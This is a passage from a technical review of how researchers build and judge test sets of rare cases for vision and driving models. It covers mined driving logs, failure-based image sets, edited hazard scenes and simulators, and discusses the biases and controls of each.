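| With d₁ only | 56.5% | 118 | 0.19 |
| With both | 47.6% | 126 | 0.53 |

Without them, the questioner mostly repeated a few types of question, such as counting, that the model was known to get wrong. A high failure rate can therefore come from many questions that test the same weakness.

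The figures also depend on another model, Gemini 3 Flash, which labelled the answers as right or wrong. People agreed with its labels on 75% of 1,200 examples, but random guessing would produce about 50% agreement because about half of the answers were wrong. The ranking of the methods may be right, but the exact percentages are uncertain.

Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger model, had a failure rate of 29.4% against the same questioner and 39.0% against a larger one. With the stronger model, the failure rate fell from 58% to 12% on questions about fine differences, but only from 57% to 50% on recognising signs. The questioner learned to pick questions that the models would fail, so these rates do not estimate how often the models misread signs in ordinary use. The study tested only small models, so it does not show how the largest current models would do.

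### What embeddings may leave out

An embedding loses some of the information in an image. Training rewards a classifier for ignoring differences unrelated to the label, such as how a particular X-ray machine sharpens its pictures. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, argue that clustering therefore misses some failures. If the sharpening still disturbs the classifier but barely changes the embeddings, the affected images will not form a group.

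Other studies suggest that the objection holds for some slices but not all. Olesen and colleagues used the classifier's own embeddings and still found the chest drains and ECG cables. The classifier relied on both, so its embeddings could be expected to represent them. In the Domino experiments, the classifier's own embeddings were also competitive on misleading correlations, but they were the weakest choice for rare subclasses and wrong labels.

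Halimi and colleagues replace the embedding with a description of the image signal. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine edges and noise (high frequencies). If F(u, v) is the strength of the pattern with horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v, the profile of the image is

P(r) = the average of |F(u, v)| over all u and v with √(u² + v²) = r.

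The profile is a single curve from coarse to fine detail. A blurred image's curve drops early, and a noisy image's curve has a raised tail. The method compares curves by their correlation, so only their shape matters, not their overall strength. It clusters images with similar curves and puts every cluster of fewer than ten images into one group of outliers.

A test with random groups supports the basic idea. The classifiers' AUROC varied more between the spectral clusters than between random groups with the same sizes and mix of labels, sometimes nearly twice as much. The pattern held for three types of network.

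For the main test, the researchers trained classifiers on X-rays from Stanford and ran them on three other collections. The table shows the difference in AUROC between the outliers and the whole test set.

| | PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | CXR-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation (fluid in the lung tissue) | −0.072 | −0.190 | −0.021 |
| Atelectasis | +0.043 | −0.209 | −0.041 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | +0.036 | −0.127 | −0.190 |

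The outliers did worse in seven of the nine tests and better in the other two. The average difference was −0.086, compared with −0.025 and −0.032 for two established methods for detecting images unlike the training data. On new images from Stanford, the outliers did not stand out, presumably because the classifiers had trained on the same range of signals.

Halimi and colleagues compared their method with those two detectors and with slices by age, sex and camera view, but not with Domino, Spotlight or any other method that clusters embeddings. Their results show that the image signal carries information about failures, but they don't show that embeddings would have missed it. They also reduced every X-ray to a height of 224 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail that differs between machines. The AUROC may not be the best measure here, since Olesen and colleagues chose the Brier score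 partly because AUROCs are hard to compare between clusters.

The outliers come from many tiny clusters and have only their unusual curves in common, so they are also not a slice in Eyuboglu and colleagues' sense. Halimi and colleagues found no obvious visual or demographic difference that would explain the results. A hospital could use the curves to send unusual X-rays to a radiologist, but it could not ask for more training images like them, because nobody knows what kind of image to collect.

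## How are rare cases collected from real data?

An evaluator who knows which cases a test set lacks can search for them. For driving, the obvious source is test fleet recordings, but nearly all of these show ordinary traffic. Companies therefore filter the recordings with software and have people review only what the software selects, so the test omits any rare case it misses.

### From 6.4 million miles to 4,021 clips

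*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset that Waymo built in this way. "E2E" stands for end-to-end driving, in which one network turns camera images into a planned path, without separate programs for detecting objects and predicting their movements.

Waymo's software had already labelled the logs with detected objects, their tracks, map features and predicted movements. The researchers wrote rules that searched these labels for unusual situations, and they used the AI model Gemini to search for scenes with particular rare objects. They sorted the results into 11 groups:

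| Group | Example of what qualifies |
|---|---|
| Construction | A closed road changes the route |
| Intersections | Other road users break the rules at a traffic light |
| Pedestrians | Someone crosses while partly hidden |
| Cyclists | A cyclist loses control nearby |
| Multi-lane manoeuvres | The car has to get round a blocked vehicle |
| Single-lane manoeuvres | A car door is open in a narrow street |
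| Cut-ins | A vehicle cuts aggressively into the lane |
| Foreign object debris | An animal, a large box or broken glass lies ahead |
| Special vehicles | An emergency vehicle blocks the road |
| Spotlight | Gemini finds a scene with an unusual object |
| Others | Anything that fits no other group |

In a trial on recent logs, the automatic search reduced 6,391,012 miles of driving to 6,888, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total. This last figure is the share of miles that passed both filters, though Xu and colleagues present it as the frequency of such events in daily driving. The reviewers never saw the 99.9% of miles that the search rejected, so the trial doesn't show how many rare events the search missed. Checking would be slow, because if the search had missed as many rare miles as it found, a reviewer would have to watch about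 3,000 miles of rejected driving to find one.

The published dataset has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, of which 2,037 are for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. The paper gives the total as about 12 hours, but 4,021 segments of that length make 22.3 hours, the figure that *nuReasoning* lists.

To show that the segments are unusual, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro view front-camera images from several driving datasets and rate each scene's rarity from 0 to 100. WOD-E2E scored well above the others, with its top tenth of scenes averaging around 93. However, the instructions defined rarity partly by complexity and risk, so a difficult but common junction could also get a high rating. Gemini had also helped choose some of the scenes. The ratings are reasonable evidence that WOD-E2E is more eventful than the other datasets, but they don't measure how often particular events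 occur.

### What the driving score measures

WOD-E2E tests how well a planner drives using camera images, so it measures perception only indirectly. The planner receives images from eight cameras, the car's recent movements and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It returns a path for the next five seconds.

Several paths may be acceptable, so comparing the plan with what the car actually did could penalise good driving. The researchers instead developed the Rater Feedback Score. For each segment, annotators choose a critical moment. Software proposes up to 64 paths from that moment and narrows them to a varied selection, usually of fewer than 12, from which the annotators pick three. They rate each path from 0 to 10, starting at 10 and deducting 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three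 paths must be good.

The scoring software compares the plan with each rated path after three and five seconds. If the rated path has s points, the plan earns

s × 0.1^max(m − 1, 0), where m = max(Δ_long / τ_long, Δ_lat / τ_lat).

Here Δ_long and Δ_lat are the distances between the plan and the rated path, along the road and sideways, and τ_long and τ_lat are the distances allowed. At 11 metres a second or faster, the plan may be 4 metres off along the road and 1 metre off sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. At lower speeds these limits shrink, down to half. The software takes the best result among the three rated paths, averages the results for the two times, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

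Suppose a fast car's plan is close to a path with 10 points and far from the other two. After three seconds it is 1.5 metres too far to the left, so m is 1.5 and the plan earns 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2. After five seconds it is back within the limits and earns 10, so its score is the average, 6.6.

A planner can score well without recognising the unusual object. If a ladder lies in the next lane, the best path may be to carry on as before, so a planner that never detected the ladder could get full marks. Another planner might detect the ladder but lose points for braking too hard. WOD-E2E has no labelled objects, so an evaluator can't count the ladders a planner detected.

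The car's own movements can also reveal the event. Under the instructions, annotators choose a frame in which the recording car has already started to react, and the planner receives the car's movement over the previous four seconds. If the car has begun to brake, a planner can continue braking without detecting the event. Xu and colleagues mention that on nuScenes, an older driving dataset, programs that only extend the car's past movement do well without any images.

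One experiment also suggests that the score is not very sensitive to the planner's visual input. On an internal test similar to WOD-E2E, adding more cameras raised a planner's score from 7.22 to 7.30. Generating several plans instead of one had a slightly larger effect, raising it to 7.39.

Scores on the public test are close together. Swin-Trajectory, a small network that uses three front cameras, scored 7.543 in 2025, while Poutine, a much larger model trained with the Rater Feedback Score as its reward, reached 7.986. *FROST-Drive* (2026) lists a planner called RAP in first place with 8.043. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) claims the best published result, 8.135, against 8.079 for the next best. The score is the mean of 11 group scores, so a large improvement on debris alone would barely change it. Some of the planners never produce a list of objects. *GGDriver* (2026)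 calls its method "perception-free" in the title, although the planner takes images from four cameras.

### The blind spot of automatic labels

A rule such as "debris in the car's path" finds a clip only if the labelling software has marked the debris. If the software misses a grey mattress on a grey road, the rule won't select the clip. The objects that are hardest to detect are therefore the most likely to be missing from the test.

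Suppose 100 clips contain debris, which is easy to detect in 60 and hard in 40. The labelling software finds 95% of the easy objects and 30% of the hard ones, so the rule collects 57 easy clips and 12 hard ones. The share of hard clips falls from 40% to 17%. Suppose a new detector has the same two success rates but makes its errors independently of the labelling software. It would miss 31% of the debris in all 100 clips, but only 16% in the 69 that the rule collected. If the two programs tend to miss the same objects, the test would understate the new detector's miss rate even more.

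Labelling software has more time to process each frame than a detector in a moving car, and it can use later frames, in which an object such as a mattress is closer. Waymo's search with Gemini may also find objects that the labels leave out. Another option is to look for unusual driving. According to *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, some earlier work selected scenes by variations in the car's path, not by type of scene. A sudden swerve can lead a reviewer to a mattress that no software labelled, if the driver or the car detected it in time to swerve.

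### Searching for low density

A rule also requires someone to think of the situation beforehand. Jiang and colleagues, who distinguished rare objects from hard ones, avoided this by looking for objects with unusual embeddings. Their aim was to improve training data, but the same search could supply a test. It worked like this:

1. They trained a lidar detector on 10% of the training clips in the Waymo Open Dataset and withheld the labels of the other 90%.
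2. For each object the detector found, they took the network's features for that part of the scene and compressed them into a shorter list of numbers.
3. They trained a flow model, described below, to estimate how densely these lists cluster around any given point.
4. Annotators labelled the objects from the sparsest regions, following each one through its clip. Software labelled the rest.
5. The researchers retrained the detector on all the labels.

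A flow model learns a reversible function that turns each list of features, x, into a point z, so that the points together follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density of that distribution is easy to calculate, and the density at x follows from it:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|.

The last term corrects for how much the function stretches or squeezes the space around x. An object's rareness is −log p(x). Suppose each object has only one feature and the function doubles it. An object with x = 0 has a density of 2 × 0.399 = 0.80 and a rareness of 0.2. An object with x = 1.5 has z = 3, far into the tail, so its density is only 2 × 0.0044 = 0.009 and its rareness is 4.7.

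The researchers also tried a method that doesn't use density. They trained five copies of the detector from different random starting points and looked for objects on which the copies disagreed. Disagreement can mean that an object is rare or that it is hard, so they discarded objects with 200 or fewer laser points and those 50 metres or more away. To compare the methods, they had each one choose 1,268 objects and counted how many were more than 7 metres long, their stand-in for rare vehicles:

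| How they chose the objects | Share over 7 metres long |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among the five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without distant or sparse objects | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, without distant or sparse objects | 31.9% |

Training on the extra labels made the detector much better at detecting long vehicles. Its AP on them was 0.436 with human labels for 10% of the clips and automatic labels for the rest. This rose to 0.571 after annotators labelled another 3% of the objects, chosen by the last method in the table. With 6%, it matched the 0.602 of a detector trained entirely on human labels.

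When the researchers sorted labelled vehicles by rareness, as measured by density, every detector they tested had lower recall on the rarer ones. This is some evidence that a test of low-density objects would be difficult as well as unusual. The same may not be true of every kind of rarity. Schmidt and colleagues could use density to tell some driving datasets apart from their training images, but those datasets were not necessarily more difficult.

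The method needs some changes for a test set. Discarding distant and sparse objects makes sense in training, but a test without them would leave out many of the cases that detectors miss. The rarest objects in the study included truck loading ramps and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, but also annotators' mistakes, so someone has to check them. More seriously, the search in step 2 covers only objects that the detector has found, so, like a rule on automatic labels, it can't select a mattress that has no bounding box.

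### Asking a language model

Researchers can also show the images themselves to an AI model and ask whether anything unusual is happening. For *nuReasoning*, a team from UCLA and the self-driving company Motional gave Gemini 3.1 Pro more than 100,000 30-second clips. Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs, but normal driving still made up 44.3% of the scene types Gemini assigned.

Gemini described each scene, summarised how the car drove, and listed anything unusual and whether it had affected the car. It then scored the clip from 1 to 10. A clip scored 3 or 4 if an odd object made no difference to the driving, 5 or 6 if the car clearly reacted, such as by yielding, and 9 or 10 if a collision was imminent. Clips that scored at least 5 went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72% of them. The final dataset has 20,000 clips, each cut to the 20 seconds around the moment of decision.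 About 80 of them (0.4%) scored 9 or 10.

This method doesn't depend on a detector's list of known classes, and requiring the car to react excludes aircraft and other harmless oddities. But this requirement also makes the selection depend on who was driving. A cautious driver may slow down for a plastic bag that a confident driver would ignore, so the same bag would count in one log but not in another.

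The model also received only one front-camera image per second. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres in that time, and a child who is visible for half a second between two parked cars may not appear in any of the images.

Experts accepted 82% of Gemini's choices and 30% of those made by Waymo's rules. This doesn't establish that Gemini selects better, because Motional's logs were already filtered and the two groups of reviewers had different criteria. Neither figure measures how many rare cases the search missed. Rules, density and language models are likely to miss different cases, so a developer could combine them and have people review a random sample of what all three rejected.

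Unlike WOD-E2E, nuReasoning comes with labelled objects, so it can test more directly whether a model perceives a scene correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69.2% of the multiple-choice questions about the geometry of a scene, but when it had to give an object's coordinates, only 2.4% of its answers were close enough to count as correct. Training on the dataset raised the scores of Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, from 47.9% to 93.3% on the multiple-choice questions and from 0.3% to 52.2% on the coordinates. Some of that improvement may come from learning the camera layout and the form of the questions.

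### Unusual objects on the road

If logs contain too few examples, researchers can put real objects on real roads and photograph them. *Lost and Found* (2016) consists of 112 stereo videos, recorded with two cameras side by side, from 13 street settings around Stuttgart. In the videos, the car approaches objects, such as lost cargo, that the researchers chose to represent what might turn up on a road. Annotators outlined every obstacle in the selected frames. The paper reports 37 types of obstacle, while *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023), a survey, reports 42, including animals, toys and people.

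Because the researchers place the objects themselves, they know what is there even if no software detects it, whereas automatic labels can miss such objects. But the researchers also choose the objects, the distances and the streets, so the videos can't be used to estimate how often such things occur. The training and test parts also share 26 of the 37 object types, according to *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025). A detector trained on the first part may therefore recognise a particular crate in the test part and still miss a crate of another kind.

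Later benchmarks adapted the Lost and Found images. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) describes a selection of 100 validation and 275 test images for the Fishyscapes benchmark, which tests whether a network detects objects outside its training classes. The selection leaves out people because networks trained on Cityscapes already recognize them. The paper also notes that the streets in Lost and Found look much like those in Cityscapes, and it introduces a new set with other road surfaces and objects. RoadObstacle21, another successor to Lost and Found, covers 12 combinations of road, light and weather in Germany and Switzerland.

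Schmidt and colleagues tested two segmentation methods on Lost and Found in 2025. Both mark areas where the network is uncertain, so they can flag an obstacle without identifying it. The table shows their AP for obstacle pixels and how many ordinary pixels they flag by mistake when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels.

| Method | AP, clear | AP, thickest artificial fog | False alarms, clear | False alarms, fog |
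|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior2Former | 66.6 | 69.6 | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| U3HS | 55.8 | 50.1 | 26.1% | 40.8% |

The better of the two methods wrongly flags about one ordinary pixel in six when it is set to catch nearly all of the obstacle pixels. That is far too many for a car that has to decide whether to brake. Neither method came close to solving the benchmark, though others may do better. The fog worsened U3HS's results but, oddly, slightly improved Prior2Former's AP.

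*CODA* (2022) uses objects that happened to be on the road. From three existing driving datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and ONCE, it selects 1,500 scenes containing objects that ordinary detectors have no class for or rarely encounter. The objects belong to more than 30 classes, with an average of about four objects per scene. Detectors trained on large driving datasets had an average recall of at most 12.8%. That result is four years old, and it partly reflects the detectors' fixed lists of classes. A detector with no class for strollers can't label one correctly, however clearly it appears.

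### Collecting a model's failures

Another way to find difficult images is to run a model on a large collection and keep the ones it gets wrong. ImageNet-A is the best-known example. Borji (2023) describes it in *Diverse, Difficult, and Odd Instances (D2O)* as 7,500 photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo that ResNet-50 misclassified.

The model that chose the images will do badly on such a test by construction, and the scores of other models depend on how much they resemble it. Suppose that models A and B each fail on 1,000 of 10,000 images, and that 600 of these failures are the same. The two are equally accurate, but a test can put either one first:

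| Images in the test | Number | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 90% | 90% |
| A's failures | 1,000 | 0% | 40% |
| B's failures | 1,000 | 40% | 0% |
| Failures of either model | 1,400 | 29% | 29% |
| Failures of both models | 600 | 0% | 0% |

A test set built from one model's failures can even rank a worse model above a better one. If model C fails on 2,000 of the 10,000 images but shares only 500 of A's 1,000 failures, it scores 50% on A's failures and beats B, although it makes twice as many errors as B overall. Building the test set from images that either A or B fails on treats those two models equally, but still gives an advantage to a third model that resembles neither.

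In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 objects that might appear upside down or from an odd angle, each in 180 random rotations. They used EfficientNet, a strong image classifier, to choose the test pictures. These were one upright view of every object, one rotated view that EfficientNet recognised and, for 45 of the objects, one rotated view that it did not. People and models then chose between two names for each picture.

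The researchers left EfficientNet out of the comparison and reported separate results for the rotated views it had recognised. On these, people were nearly always right, and SWAG, the best of five other image classifiers, scored 82%. SWAG scored 70.1% across all the rotated views, which implies about 58% on those EfficientNet had failed to recognise, little better than guessing. Selecting EfficientNet's failures therefore made the other classifiers look worse, but people were still clearly ahead on the views it had recognised. Some bias probably remains, because the wrong name in each pair also came from EfficientNet's guesses. Gemini 1.5 Flash did almost as well as people, scoring 97.7% on the rotated views, against 98.9% for people with unlimited time.

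Failure sets are still useful because they focus annotators' time on a model's weaknesses. When a model gets 99% of a standard test right, 99 out of 100 labelled images reveal nothing about those weaknesses. A developer who wants to repair model A can work directly from the images A gets wrong. Later models that do well on ImageNet-A have also overcome many of the difficulties that made ResNet-50 fail. But a set of A's failures can't be used to rank A against another model, or to estimate how often either will fail in use.

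### Mixing easy and hard images

Borji objects that test sets built from a model's failures show only its worst case, and that a model that can classify very hard images won't necessarily classify easy ones correctly. He chose the images for his alternative dataset, D2O, without using a classifier's errors. He searched Flickr and Google with phrases such as "odd helmet" and added pictures from image generators such as DALL-E 2. D2O has 8,060 images in 36 classes, 29 of which are also in ImageNet. Three annotators checked every label.

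He ran ten classifiers on D2O and on 393 images from the ImageNet-A classes that the two sets share:

| | D2O | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten classifiers | about 30% | about 5% |
| Best classifier | about 60% | about 40% |

The best of the ten classifiers tested on D2O had learned from billions of social media pictures and scored about 20 points higher than the second best. ImageNet-A was difficult partly because its pictures were cluttered. As with ObjectNet, it was often unclear which object the label referred to. When Borji cropped the pictures by hand to show only the labeled object, the classifiers did much better, even though the cropped pictures had a low resolution. These classifiers date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

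D2O avoids the bias towards models unlike ResNet-50, but its images are not a representative sample either, because Borji looked for odd items. The classes include drawings, sculptures and people made of wire or matches. Microsoft's object detector found a person in only 27.4% of the 1,217 "person" images, even though Borji also accepted answers such as "snowman" and "doll". That is a poor result for a program that tags artwork, but it is little evidence of how well the detector finds pedestrians in photographs.

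Borji says that D2O predicts models' average performance, but this would be true only for users whose images are as unusual as those in D2O. A mixed test is more suitable for such an estimate if its makers record how they chose each image, because an evaluator can then reweight the results to match real frequencies. Search phrases like "odd helmet" don't provide that information, because nobody knows what fraction of helmets in use are odd.

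## Can rare cases be created by editing or simulation?

An evaluator who can't find enough rare cases in driving logs can make them by editing ordinary images or building scenes in a simulator. Both methods also allow a paired test, in which the evaluator changes only one factor in a scene and compares the model's outputs, so any difference must come from that change.

### One scene, one change

Suppose an evaluator has 100 street photographs, each with one pedestrian in full view. She makes five versions of each by pasting in the same parked van, first beside the pedestrian and then further across, so that it hides 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the body. A detector gives these results:

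| Share of the body hidden | Pedestrians found | Lost compared with 0% | Gained compared with 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95 | – | – |
| 20% | 94 | 2 | 1 |
| 40% | 88 | 8 | 1 |
| 60% | 61 | 35 | 1 |
| 80% | 22 | 73 | 0 |

The same 100 people appear in every row, with the same clothes, size and lighting, so differences in these can't explain the fall from 95 to 61, though they might in driving logs. The van's presence can't explain it either, since the van is in all five versions. If the detector had found 99 pedestrians in the original photographs, the evaluator would also know that pasting in the van reduced detections by four even when it hid no one.

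The result applies to vans that hide one side of a pedestrian's body, and a low wall that hides the legs might have a different effect. The result also doesn't show how often pedestrians are 60% hidden when the system is in use.

*Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) tests programs that count objects by controlling occlusion in a similar way. In one of its test sets, rectangles cover 25% to 35% of each vehicle's bounding box, so the hidden share of the vehicle itself may differ.

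### Corrupting the whole image

The simplest edits degrade an entire picture. ImageNet-C, from 2019, applied noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions to ImageNet pictures at five strengths, and COCO-C did much the same for object detection. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, and the old labels usually remain valid because the objects in the picture don't change. Schmidt and colleagues ran a test of this kind with artificial fog. But degrading a picture can't add a mattress to the road or a pedestrian behind a van, so these tests cover rare conditions but not rare objects or combinations.

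### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) edited pictures from COCO, keeping the objects but changing their surroundings, and ran five detectors on the edited pictures. Some edits rotated, resized or moved one object, and a program filled the hole it left. Others replaced the background with a plain colour, a gradient, noise or a photograph of another place.

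For the main test with photographs, they placed the objects from 1,079 single-object pictures on 30 backgrounds each. The table shows the changes relative to the original pictures:

| Detector | AP | Missed objects | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | −19% | +90% | −61% |
| RF-DETR | −22% | +184% | −53% |
| D-FINE | −13% | +152% | −33% |
| Faster R-CNN | −11% | +227% | −42% |
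| YOLO26 | −7% | +159% | −48% |

These are relative changes, so a detector that had missed 5 objects in 100 would miss about 16 after a 227% rise. Faster R-CNN's misses more than tripled while its AP fell by only 11%. The researchers counted misses at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25, whereas AP covers all thresholds.

The researchers conclude that the detectors tended to return no box instead of a wrong one. The drop in false positives is weak evidence for this, because they had chosen backgrounds without recognisable objects, which left little to mistake for an object. A separate, more convincing analysis counted an object as located if any box fitted it, even one with a confidence of 0.01. On the least suitable backgrounds, the share of located objects fell by 22.5%, but the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%.

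To measure how well an object o suits a type of place p, the researchers used normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / −log₂ P(o, p)

Here P(o, p) is the share of images that show the object in that type of place, and P(o) and P(p) are the shares for the object and the place separately. The value is 0 if the two occur together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if neither occurs without the other. Pizza has a value of 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

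Surprisingly, the detectors did best on backgrounds of moderate suitability, where the share of located objects fell by 3.6%, compared with 9.9% on the most suitable backgrounds. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that a typical setting creates precise expectations about lighting, scale and position, which a pasted object violates. They found the same pattern in unedited COCO pictures, where, compared with the middle group, AP was 23% to 35% lower for objects in the least suitable places and 6% to 14% lower for those in the most suitable. But these groups contain different objects, and AP may be lower in very typical settings only because the objects there are smaller or more crowded.

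Much of the drop in performance came from changing the background at all. When the researchers sorted backgrounds by the spelling of their names, which made the choice effectively random, the detectors still missed 40% to 126% more objects than in the original pictures.

### Hazards on real streets

ContextShift tests perception by scoring the bounding boxes that a detector returns. Several recent benchmarks insert hazards into street scenes and score what the model decides to do about them.

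*CoLT-Drive* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to put 50 kinds of obstacle into 29 street scenes. The benchmark has 3,536 images, half of which are copies with the other vehicles removed, so that a model can't infer the right action from the traffic alone. For each image, the model chooses a speed action, such as "slow down", and a steering action, such as "nudge left". An answer is correct if the pair is on a list of acceptable pairs that three people drew up. In the table, the overall accuracy covers all the images, and the other columns cover only those with traffic.

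| Accuracy (%) | Overall | People and animals | Rigid objects | Road damage and spills | Full blockages | Harmless objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.0 | 91.7 | 64.8 | 79.3 | 81.0 | 91.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 59.3 | 99.7 | 13.8 | 27.6 | 66.6 | 85.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 50.3 | 36.2 | 30.0 | 35.6 | 38.3 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B after driving training | 32.4 | 29.3 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 16.9 | 88.3 |

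Training Qwen3-VL-2B, a small general model, on ordinary driving raised its accuracy on ordinary scenes from 12.4% to 58.3% but made the model worse on the inserted obstacles. A team that tested only on ordinary scenes would have missed this decline.

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model detected the obstacle. Alpamayo 1.5 may have missed many of the fallen ladders and shopping carts, or it may have recognised them and chosen to stay in lane when it should have steered round them.

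*ExceptionDrive* scores planned paths instead of named actions. It combined 850 nuScenes scenes with 21 editing tasks, such as adding a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. An AI model judged 3,446 of the 17,850 combinations suitable, an image editor inserted the hazards, and 3,181 edited scenes passed review. Seven planners then produced a path for each original scene and its edited version.

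The unsafe rate is the share of paths that enter the hazard's area. The main score also rewards distance. A path that enters the area gets 0, and any other path gets

min(d / d_safe, 1),

where d is its smallest distance from the hazard and d_safe is the required distance. If the planner must keep 1 metre away and passes at 40 centimetres, it gets 0.4.

The planners did badly, with unsafe rates between 78% and 92% and average scores between 4.9% and 21.0%. Impromptu VLA changed its paths the most after the edits but still entered the hazard's area in 79% of cases, so larger changes don't necessarily make a path safer. ST-P3, the oldest of the seven, had the best score, but this may be because its original paths would already have avoided some of the hazards. The main results don't show how often that was the case.

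Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, make that comparison. They rendered 3D models of pedestrians and cars into real scenes, at points the recording car had reached 0.5 to 2 seconds later. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed. They scored both of a model's plans, the one for the original scene and the one for the edited scene, against the inserted object. The improvement is

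share of safe plans with the object visible − share of safe plans without it.

The original plan shows what would have happened if the model had ignored the object, so a planner gets no credit for a path that would have missed it anyway.

A standard detector found the inserted objects in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images, but the driving models reacted weakly. In four of the six models, the improvement was at most 2.1 percentage points for pedestrians and 5.6 for cars. Alpamayo 1.5 improved most, by 35.7 points for a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, but 62% of its plans in that test were still unsafe. Some of the closest hazards were unavoidable. At 40 km/h, a car needs 7.7 metres to stop even if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it cannot stop before a hazard half a second, or 5.6 metres, ahead. Leaving out those collisions barely changed the results.

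The detector's success shows that the objects were recognisable, but not that the driving models recognised them. The two Alpamayo models provide better evidence because they write out their reasoning before they plan. In that reasoning they recognised the inserted pedestrians, but they mostly failed to act on them. In another model, ReCogDrive, retraining only the part that produces the path made it brake much harder, which suggests that the rest of the network already represented the hazard. Improving these models' pedestrian detection, as measured by a test, would probably not have fixed the problem.

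### Is it the hazard or the editing?

The main objection to these tests is that a model may fail because of traces left by the editing. An inserted mattress may have unnatural edges, the wrong shadow or a different grain from the rest of the picture. If a detector misses it for one of these reasons, the evaluator might wrongly conclude that the detector has trouble with mattresses. Traces can also make a test too easy, for example if an unnaturally sharp outline makes the mattress stand out.

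One control is to insert a common object by the same method. Suppose a detector misses 60% of inserted mattresses, 8% of inserted cars, and 5% of real cars of similar size at similar distances. The editing then seems to add about 3 percentage points to the miss rate, far too little to explain the misses on mattresses. This assumes that the editing works equally well for both objects, but an image generator may also have been trained on fewer images of mattresses on roads than of cars, and so render mattresses less convincingly.

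As a related control, CoLT-Drive includes harmless objects, such as plastic bags and flat cardboard, inserted in the same way as the dangerous ones. A model that reacted to any edited patch should do badly on these. Most models did well, but the control is weaker than it looks because slowing down is an acceptable answer for some harmless objects. Tang and colleagues' own model chose to slow down in 84.7% of the benchmark's cases and was still right in 83.7% of the cases with harmless objects and traffic.

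In ContextShift, moving an object within its own photograph increased misses by 16% on average, far less than new backgrounds did. This is the nearest equivalent to cutting an object out and pasting it back in the same place, which the researchers did not test. They also tried five ways of blending objects into new backgrounds, from plain cut-and-paste to heavy smoothing, and found that the size of the effect varied but the pattern stayed the same. Both results suggest that editing traces are not the main cause of the additional misses, though the moved objects came from a different selection of pictures.

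Human viewers can catch clumsy edits. Tang and colleagues had five people rate 250 edited and 75 real images without knowing which were which. On a scale of 1 to 5, the edited images averaged 4.31 for realism and the real ones 4.58. The averages for the five kinds of obstacle were close, from 4.18 to 4.40. For ExceptionDrive, an AI model reviewed the edits, and people then inspected 168 of those it had approved and accepted 163. Neither check rules out traces that people can't see, like the unusual signals in Halimi and colleagues' X-rays.

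The most direct control is to test the same models on real examples of the same kind. Tang and colleagues did this with 75 photographs of rare cases. The models ranked in a similar order on these and on edited images, with a rank correlation of 0.93 and 70 of the 78 pairs of models in the same order. The version of Qwen3-VL-2B trained on ordinary driving was again worse than the original, by 30.7% to 49.3%. This is good evidence that the benchmark ranks models sensibly, but 75 photographs are too few to check each kind of obstacle.

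| Benchmark | Common or harmless objects inserted | Human check | Real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextShift | Objects moved within their own pictures | None reported | Unedited COCO pictures |
| CoLT-Drive | Harmless objects | Blind ratings | 75 photographs |
| *ExceptionDrive* | None reported | Inspection of 168 edits | None reported |
| ReactBench-AD | Pedestrians and cars, checked with a detector | None reported | Used to test the retrained model |

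Another option is to start with a photograph of a real hazard and edit the hazard out. The rare case is then unedited, and any traces of editing are in the ordinary version. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes objects one at a time from nuScenes pictures and fills the gaps with plausible background, because black patches would be unlike normal driving images. However, *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) notes that effects outside a removed object's outline, such as its shadow, can still imply that it is there.

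### Simulated and reconstructed streets

A simulator can produce pairs of scenes that differ in only one way and continue over time. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to run the same scene three times, which can't be done on a real street. In one example, a vehicle emerges from a side street in the first run. In the second, the test car moves differently while everything else repeats exactly, and in the third the vehicle never emerges. But CARLA's images look artificial, and Theodoridis and colleagues argue that models trained on real images can't be tested there without a large gap in appearance between training and test images. Simulators built from real recordings produce more natural images, but they redraw the whole image, so an edited scene no longer matches the original recording pixel for pixel.

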